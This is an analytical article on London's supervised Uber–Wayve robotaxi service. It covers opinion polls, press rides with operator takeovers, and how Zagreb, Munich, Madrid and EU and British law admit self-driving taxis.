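More than 100,000 London customers surveyed through Uber's app said they would choose a self-driving taxi, according to Eastern Eye's *Uber's robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride*. This is so close to the size of the interest list in August that it may be the same figure described differently. Without the number who said no, the figure can't show what share of Uber's customers want the cars.

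### What people worry about

Respondents to the June survey could pick up to three concerns:

| Concern | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| How the car responds to unexpected situations | 48% |
| Road danger or collisions | 41% |
| System failure or technical problems | 39% |
| No human driver | 28% |
| New technology, not yet fully tested | 28% |
| Job losses | 25% |
| Hacking | 13% |
| Cost | 12% |
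| Privacy | 7% |
| Congestion | 6% |

Congestion ranks last among the concerns, although Caroline Russell, who chairs the Transport Committee, considers it the biggest question for TfL. The low ranking doesn't mean Londoners have considered and rejected the traffic argument, because respondents could choose only three concerns, which lowers the ranking of anything less frightening than a crash. Only 7% chose privacy, for example, but when YouGov asked about it directly, 73% had little or no trust in the companies to handle their personal data.

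Men, people aged 35 to 49, Asian Londoners, inner Londoners and private renters were more likely than others to support the cars and to say they would use them. People in middle-class occupations were also more supportive. Women were more worried about road danger, while White Londoners and disabled Londoners were more worried about unexpected situations. The GLA gives no percentages for these groups, so it is unclear how large the differences are.

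Disabled Londoners were not significantly more likely than others to support driverless cars or to expect to use them, although the companies and their trade body expect disabled people to benefit especially. The sample probably included only a couple of hundred disabled people, so it may have been too small to show a modest difference.

YouGov found more support in inner London than in outer London, which is awkward for anyone who sees the cars mainly as an answer to poor transport in the suburbs. Bassam Mahfouz, who represents Ealing and Hillingdon on the Assembly, told Jaffer of "a lot of excitement", particularly among people in outer London who use minicabs more often. He may be right about these people, who could be a keen minority in the suburbs. But if demand is stronger in the centre, companies have another reason to send their cars there, as the former TfL director Thomas Ableman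 fears they will.

The London Assembly reported that Russell called the strength of opposition "concerning" and said the DfT and TfL should take it seriously. The survey is a good reason to make companies show how their cars handle emergencies, since that was the most common worry. It is a weaker reason to refuse consent, because the three leading concerns are all about safety and performance, which evidence could confirm or dispel. The sign-ups don't offset the opposition, because cyclists have to share the road with the cars whether or not they signed up.

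### Polls since the launch

Two months after the launch, most Londoners still felt uncomfortable about self-driving cars, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*. They also tended to believe that such cars would one day be as safe as those with human drivers. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

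It is hard to tell whether the London launch changed anyone's mind, and a dozen cars in one city were very unlikely to affect national opinion much. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, and another 22% said they would feel comfortable only in good weather. The later figure of 73% lies between that 59% and the combined 81% who had at least some reservation. The questions were different, and the two polls are consistent with no change in opinion.

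In June, job losses ranked sixth among Londoners' fears about self-driving cars. In November, they were Britons' greatest fear, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. Concern may have grown, but the November finding covers the whole country and the wording may have differed.

Londoners are more relaxed about self-driving trains than self-driving cars. Most would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. They are already used to automatic trains, which the Docklands Light Railway has run with staff aboard since 1987. Familiarity may eventually make people more comfortable with self-driving cars too, though trains run on their own tracks and don't have to deal with cyclists.

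### What reporters and politicians saw

Most published accounts come from rides that Wayve or Uber arranged. The earliest describe rides in test cars before the service opened. Robert Hart, a reporter for The Verge, rode around north London after the companies announced their plans in 2025 and found the car "a little timid" but humanlike. It avoided a blind man who walked out in front of it. Fortune (2026) reported that an Associated Press reporter took a three-mile demonstration ride in early 2026.

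The BBC's *London's driverless revolution* describes a more demanding ride in June, with a Wayve employee aboard as well as the safety operator. The car overtook a bus that had pulled in, while vans and cyclists came the other way, and left room for a bicycle. The ride impressed the correspondent, who had been in a self-driving car on the A3 ten years earlier. That car failed to recognise a road sweeper and accelerated into it.

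The correspondent also admired the car for accelerating over a zebra crossing while pedestrians dithered at the edge without stepping onto it. This felt decisive to a passenger, but the Highway Code tells drivers to give way to people waiting to cross. If those pedestrians were waiting, the car may have seemed decisive because it didn't give way to them, and a driving examiner might have marked that as a fault.

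Karen Teale, a black cab driver, told the BBC that cabbies laugh at the test cars for "going down the tunnels the wrong way". Teale is a competitor, and her remark may not describe Wayve's system, since several companies were testing by then and a person may have been driving.

Russell took the ride she described to Jaffer as "really quite dull" on 15 June, when Assembly members visited Wayve's headquarters near King's Cross. The companies hope for roughly that reaction from passengers, but her other remarks were more cautious. She told Loubser, in *So, would you let a Robocab take you home?*, that the car had gone "very very slowly" and that, with a camera running, everyone was bound to do things as properly as possible. She felt neither safer nor less safe than with a human driver.

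During press rides in Westminster on 1 September, the operator briefly took control of the car on AFP's ride, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The operator did not take over for a reporter who rode with Alex Kendall and whose account appeared in The Irish Times. A CBS News reporter also rode in one of the cars that week.

Eastern Eye retold the fullest account of an intervention, which comes from the first ride by a British journalist. The car handled traffic lights and roadworks, and moved off correctly when a cyclist at a mini roundabout waved it forward. Then, on a narrow side road, the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded, and the operator took over for a few seconds. Wayve said afterwards that the operator had chosen to take over and that it was confident the software would have managed.

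Wayve may well be right, since the car had already braked, but neither the journalist nor anyone else in the back seat could tell.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds posted about a first trip in one of the cars, and the independent MP Rosie Duffield replied by questioning the need for them, according to TaxiPoint's *BACKING BLACK CABS*. Duffield said licensed black cab drivers were already being "steadily pushed out".

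### What one ride can show

A reporter who takes a single ride can see the software do something difficult, such as overtake a bus with cyclists coming the other way, but learns very little about how reliably it does so. If a car needed its operator to take over once every ten miles on average, which is far too often for a driverless service, about 74% of reporters (e^(−0.3)) would still complete a three-mile ride without a takeover.

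Another weakness of arranged rides is that the company can choose the time, streets and operator. Even so, two takeovers on a handful of short press rides suggest that interventions were fairly common in central London in September, though some or all of them may have been unnecessary.

### Whether a ride changes people's minds

The BBC's correspondent was much less sceptical after the ride. Russell's ride reassured her about safety, but she was just as worried about congestion and jobs. Both reactions fit Siddartha Khastgir's view that first-hand experience builds trust, as long as trust in the driving isn't mistaken for support for the service.

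A poll showing that riders are keener on self-driving cars than everyone else would be weak evidence that riding makes people like them more, because people who choose to ride probably liked the cars already. Many people also don't know whether they have been in one. *I have been in a driverless car… probably!* (Moran, 2026) reports that 11.5% of 1,000 British residents said in March 2026 that they had, but follow-up questions showed that only 6% had.

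Uber is well placed to run a fair test because it has far more volunteers than rides. If 12 cars each make 24 trips a day, giving each of 140,000 people one ride would take about 16 months, and who gets a ride sooner depends partly on luck. Uber could survey a random sample of people on the list now, then survey them again when some, but not all, have been matched. The results would apply only to volunteers and to rides with an operator in the front seat.

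### Paying passengers since September

Passengers can rate the car out of five, according to City AM's *Uber launches 'autonomous' cabs in London*. As of early December, neither company appears to have published an average rating, a typical wait, the number of complaints or how many people turned down a Wayve car. The press also seems to have published no detailed accounts from ordinary passengers. Tips don't indicate satisfaction either, because the app doesn't prompt for one after a robotaxi ride, Newsday (2026) reported.

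If each car made only ten trips a day, 12 cars would have completed about 11,000 rides by then. So few public complaints from that many rides suggest that most were uneventful. However, the cars may have completed fewer rides than that, and passengers probably wouldn't contact a newspaper about a four-minute delay behind a skip.

An average rating would be hard to interpret because customers who opt in are more likely to be matched with a Wayve car, so many passengers will be enthusiasts. Some will also be rating the operator. The share of customers who refuse a Wayve car would be more useful, particularly among those who never opted in. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 85% of Britons chose a taxi with a human driver and 6% chose a driverless one when cost and convenience were equal. Uber's customers now face a similar choice at the same price, but the Wayve car still has a person at the wheel and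 refusing it may mean a longer wait. If most customers accept, the polls are a poor guide to how Londoners will treat supervised cars. Uber would have to measure refusals again once the cars ran without an operator.

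## How the rest of Europe is admitting robotaxis

As of early December 2026, no European city appears to have driverless taxis that the public can book. Zagreb, Croatia, comes closest. Invited passengers have been riding there with nobody at the wheel since September, and the company running the cars expects to open these rides to everyone in 2027. Europe is well behind the United States and China, partly because its governments require more approvals first and partly because the companies came late. Onboard operators and small fleets limit the harm that faulty software can do, but making a company seek approval again in each country is harder to justify.

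### How far behind Europe is

When London's service opened, the Associated Press wrote that Europe had taken "a more cautious approach" than the United States and China, where cars in several cities run with no human driver. Zagreb's robotaxis had completed just over 5,000 rides in their first six months, according to Mrazović (2026) in *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*, a report for the Croatian news agency Hina. Waymo's cars in California complete about 51,000 rides a day.

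Regulators are not the only cause of the delay. AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) described this year's European trials as "seven years behind schedule", but developers in America also missed their early dates. Waymo was only about to start mapping Munich in late August 2026, so German officials are unlikely to have delayed it before then.

In the United States, Waymo also kept an operator on board at first, and drove millions of miles around Phoenix that way. The rules for approving vehicles differ more. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and each state decides whether driverless cars may use its roads. In Europe an official body has to approve a vehicle before it goes on the road, so a company with a new kind of car has to wait for someone to write a test for it.

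Some of these bodies have sped up. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) describes a wave of approvals across the European Union (EU) that came faster than expected. Its examples are Tesla's "FSD" system and driverless lorries that run between Lidl supermarket warehouses. A driver must still supervise Tesla's system, so its approval is weak evidence about robotaxis. The lorries are better evidence, though driving between known warehouses is easier than taking passengers wherever they want to go.

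### Zagreb, Uber's first European robotaxi city

Uber began offering robotaxis in Zagreb on 19 August 2026, two weeks before London. The Chinese company Pony.ai supplies the driving software, and the Croatian company Verne owns the cars and runs the service, according to AsiaOne's *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe* (2026), a Reuters report. As in London, a licensed operator supervises every ride, and Uber may offer customers who request an UberX or Comfort a self-driving car.

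Verne had already been selling rides through its own app since 8 April, also with operators on board, as Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) reported. The cars then served about 90 square kilometres, including Zagreb's airport, according to Just Auto. That is about 6% the size of Greater London, where Wayve's cars go almost everywhere except the airports.

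The car is an electric Arcfox Alpha T5, made by the Chinese manufacturer BAIC. Verne has removed the front passenger seat to make more room and added a large screen. The companies did not disclose the fleet's size when Uber joined, according to *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb* (Popa, 2026).

The service is small. It gave about 5,000 rides between 8 April and 13 October, or about 27 a day, which one or two busy cars could manage. By 10 September the fleet had driven more than 200,000 kilometres, according to the companies' release, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026). It had given at most about 5,000 rides by then, so the cars drove at least 40 kilometres per ride. Few trips in a zone of 90 square kilometres can be half that long, so the cars probably did most of their driving without a customer. Some of that driving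 may have been testing, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a mature service would run empty.

The release also gives an average passenger rating of 4.7 out of 5, a figure still missing for London.

### The rides without an operator

On 10 September Verne and Pony.ai started test rides in Zagreb with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars follow a 22-kilometre route that links Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport.

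Reports conflict on who can take the driverless test rides in Zagreb. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, wrote that passengers book them through the Uber app. But the companies' release limits them to invited passengers, and Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* reports that they are not commercial and that neither the Verne nor the Uber app offers them. The Croatian account is more likely right because it agrees with the release. Popa may have confused the test rides with the supervised rides that Uber sells.

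A Hina reporter and photographer took one of the driverless rides in October. Mrazović writes that the car coped with traffic lights, junctions and pedestrian crossings and never braked sharply. Verne limits its cars to 80 km/h for now, and each has a direct link to an operations centre in case something unexpected happens. Verne plans to extend the driverless routes to more than 100 kilometres of road across the city, at first only for its own employees. It expects to open driverless rides to everyone in Zagreb in 2027, with a fleet of 30 cars.

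Starting with one route helps engineers find out where the software struggles before they remove the operator, because a car that drives the route ten times a day passes every junction on it about 300 times in a month. They learn much less about how the software handles other streets. Wayve could also start with a few streets in London, although that would be somewhat at odds with its claim that the software can drive anywhere.

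Pony.ai relies on more preparation than Wayve. Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told Hina that the system had been given every road sign, crossing, cycle path and tram track in Zagreb. Pony.ai had also already driven more than 40 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel, mostly or entirely in China, and it applied under Croatia's rules for tests, whereas Wayve would need a British permit to carry passengers without an operator. Mapping therefore can't be assumed to explain why Zagreb got driverless test rides first.

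Cindrić also expects all self-driving systems to soon be much the same, so Verne won't build its own. If he is right, the software will become cheap, and most of the profit will go to whoever has the customers or runs the fleet. Wayve's investors are betting on the opposite. Uber has backed both companies, so it stands to gain either way.

In both Zagreb and London, a company needs the city's agreement as well as the state's. Zagreb must amend one of its regulations before anyone can sell rides without an operator, according to Antunović (2026), in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*. The proposed amendment would not confine the cars to particular roads or districts, while London's politicians are asking for tighter control.

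### Munich, Madrid and a plan for 2,000 cars

Waymo plans to start driverless rides in Munich in 2027, after human drivers have mapped the city in its cars, according to Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026). Despite the headline, Verne's robotaxis in Zagreb, which is also in the EU, have carried paying passengers since April. Waymo could still be the first to sell driverless rides in the EU, but Verne aims to start them in the same year.

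Germany has had a law for robotaxi services since 2021. The federal vehicle authority approves the car, state authorities approve the area where it will drive, and a qualified person must supervise it remotely. Waymo therefore needs two separate decisions in Munich, much as Uber and Wayve do in London. In London, however, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and TfL both decide on the service itself.

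In Spain the authorities have cleared Waymo to test, and the company is aiming for passenger rides in Madrid in 2027, according to EconoTimes.

Uber and Pony.ai have the largest published plan, for more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe. If they divided the cars evenly among five cities, each would have about 400, more than 25 times the number TfL has approved for Wayve. Uber and its partners said in August that they would name the next cities later in the year.

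| Place and companies | Cars | Operator on board | Permission | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb: Verne, Pony.ai and Uber | Not disclosed | Yes | Commercial rides with an operator | Since April 2026; on Uber since August |
| Zagreb: Verne and Pony.ai | 30 planned for 2027 | No | Tests with invited passengers only | Tests since September 2026; public rides expected in 2027 |
| Munich: Waymo | – | Human drivers during mapping | Needs approval of the car and of the area | Driverless rides planned for 2027 |
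| Madrid: Waymo | – | – | Cleared for tests | Rides planned for 2027 |
| Europe: Uber and Pony.ai | More than 2,000 planned | At first | Needed in each country, or from the EU | – |
| London: Uber and Wayve | Up to 15 | Yes | Private hire licences, one-year trial | Since September 2026 |
| London: Waymo | About 100 | Yes | Tests without passengers | Testing now |
| London: Freenow and Baidu | – | Yes | Tests without public rides | Since July 2026; public rides expected in 2027 |

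Switzerland, which is outside the EU, also has a service, in the Furttal, a valley of small towns near Zurich. Passengers there can book self-driving cars in a pilot called Iamo, the country's first robotaxi service open to the public, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s first robotaxi takes to the road* (2026). The term "self-driving" doesn't establish whether the Furttal already has what Zagreb is still preparing.

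### What the EU approves, and what it leaves to its members

To sell an ordinary new car model in the EU, a manufacturer needs approval from only one member country's authority, and the other 26 countries must then accept it. In 2022 the EU created a similar procedure for fully automated vehicles in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The developer has to show that it manages safety properly, submit its tests for assessment, and report problems once the vehicles are in use. The procedure covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, as well as cars that park themselves.

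The EU limits these approvals to small production runs of up to 1,500 passenger cars of each type a year. Popa calls this the only EU-wide route for a fully automated car. A company that doesn't use it has to rely on national permission, which is valid only in that country. Verne's Croatian permission, for example, wouldn't let its driverless cars carry passengers into Slovenia, about 25 kilometres from Zagreb.

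The cap of 1,500 cars of each type per year makes little difference yet. It is 50 times the fleet Verne plans for 2027, and Uber and Pony.ai could bring in their 2,000 cars over two years using a single type. The cap would matter to a company that wanted to replace a large share of a country's taxis. Deploying 25,000 robotaxis of one type, the number in Uber's agreement with Waabi, would take 17 years. The cap also probably discourages carmakers from designing a car with no steering wheel, because they need to sell a lot of cars to recover the design cost.

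EU approval covers the vehicle but not the taxi service. Member countries write their own traffic laws and decide who is liable after a crash, and cities often license the taxis. A car with EU approval could therefore still need a change in Zagreb's regulations before it carried paying passengers without an operator.

The EU has begun to loosen these arrangements. In its March 2025 plan for the car industry, the European Commission promised large cross-border test areas and wider approvals, starting with automated parking. In June 2026 France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries signed a declaration on coordinating tests across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026). The declaration does not create a common permit, and Popa still reported the cap of 1,500 three months later.

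Cars designed without driver's controls face a further obstacle. Verne has used €89.7 million from Croatia's recovery plan to develop a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, but Cindrić told Hina that the rules needed to put it on the road don't yet exist. For now, Verne's passengers ride in a converted Chinese SUV that drives itself but still has a steering wheel. An agency is assessing whether Verne met the conditions of the grant, and the company has said it will repay the full amount if it has to.

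### How Britain's law differs

Britain left the EU's vehicle approval system when it left the EU, so approval in one doesn't allow a car to operate in the other. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also regulates many matters that the EU leaves to member states, such as advertising and passenger permits.

British law sets no national limit on the number of cars and relies instead on the local consent that each permit needs. This suits taxis better than the EU's cap does, because a thousand robotaxis would matter far more in Zagreb alone than spread across the EU. But the EU offers a much bigger market, since one approval can open 27 countries to a car, even if each country then sets its own requirements for the service.

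The planned United Nations regulation on automated driving could bring British and EU rules closer together. Britain and the EU both belong to the agreement under which countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation accept one another's approvals. If both adopt the new regulation, Wayve could have its driving system assessed once for London and Munich, though it would still need permission to run a taxi service in each city.

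### London among the others

Sandle reported that London was Uber's second robotaxi city in Europe. No other European capital has attracted more of the large developers. Waymo has roughly 100 test cars in London, about seven times as many as TfL has cleared for Wayve's public rides.

According to EconoTimes, Freenow and Baidu have been testing in Brent since July and demonstrated the RT6, a vehicle Baidu designed as a robotaxi, on 22 October. In one respect they threaten Uber more directly than Waymo does, because Londoners already order taxis through Freenow's app.

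Of Wayve, Waymo and Baidu, only Wayve has a public service in London, but it has the least experience of driving without an operator. Waymo and Baidu have already run driverless services elsewhere and could apply for a permit without first selling supervised rides, so Wayve's early start gives it no legal priority.

A fleet the size of Waymo's would also be much more useful for measuring safety. If each car drove 150 miles a day, 100 driverless cars would take about a year to cover the 5.4 million injury-free miles needed to match the average British vehicle, while Verne's 30 would take more than three years.

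### Whether the caution is worth it

Europe has less to gain from safer cars than America does. The EU has about 45 road deaths a year per million people, compared with about 115 in the United States, partly because Americans drive more. A robotaxi that is much safer than the average driver in Texas might be only slightly safer than the average driver in Sweden. Industriemagazin's *Fahrerlose Robotaxis*, an Austrian trade article, lists narrow streets and unsettled liability questions among Europe's difficulties. Both are reasons to test locally before a large fleet arrives.

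If the cars turn out to be safer than ordinary vehicles, delaying them will allow some avoidable collisions, but few while fleets are small. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover 82 million miles a year. Ordinary British vehicles are involved in about 46 injury collisions over that distance, so even cars that never crashed could prevent only about 46 a year. The number of avoidable collisions would grow quickly if governments kept the same limits for ten years while the software improved.

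The weakest part of Europe's approach is that countries repeat each other's checks. Some of what a car needs to learn is local: Zagreb has trams, London drives on the left, and Wayve found that handling road signs carried over between countries less easily than basic safety. A new country has good reason to check those things, but little reason to check again whether the brakes work when a computer fails or whether the developer investigates its own mistakes properly. Large companies can afford to repeat the work in every country, while a small European developer may run out of money.

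Separate national permissions also tend to spread the evidence across countries. Thirty cars in one city provide little evidence about injuries, but 120 cars running the same software in four cities could drive 5.4 million miles in about ten months. Regulators could combine the results only if each country recorded mileage, collisions and software versions in the same way. The 17 countries that signed the June declaration could agree to record them that way without giving up control over their own streets.

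European industry gains little from the current caution in approving robotaxis. The EU's first commercial robotaxi service uses a Chinese car and Chinese driving software, and most of the rides planned for Munich and Madrid would be in an American company's cars. Slower approvals give European developers time to catch up but leave them few places near home to gain experience.

Even a good year in London would be of limited help to other European cities. Munich would learn almost nothing from it about Waymo's cars, or Zagreb about Pony.ai's, because Wayve's software is different. If Wayve applied to run a service in Munich, its London record would be relevant, particularly how often operators had to prevent a collision on crowded streets. Munich would still want to see the software handle German signs and trams with an operator on board, but it could reasonably ask for a shorter trial than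 London's, provided Wayve handed over the intervention records it has so far kept private.
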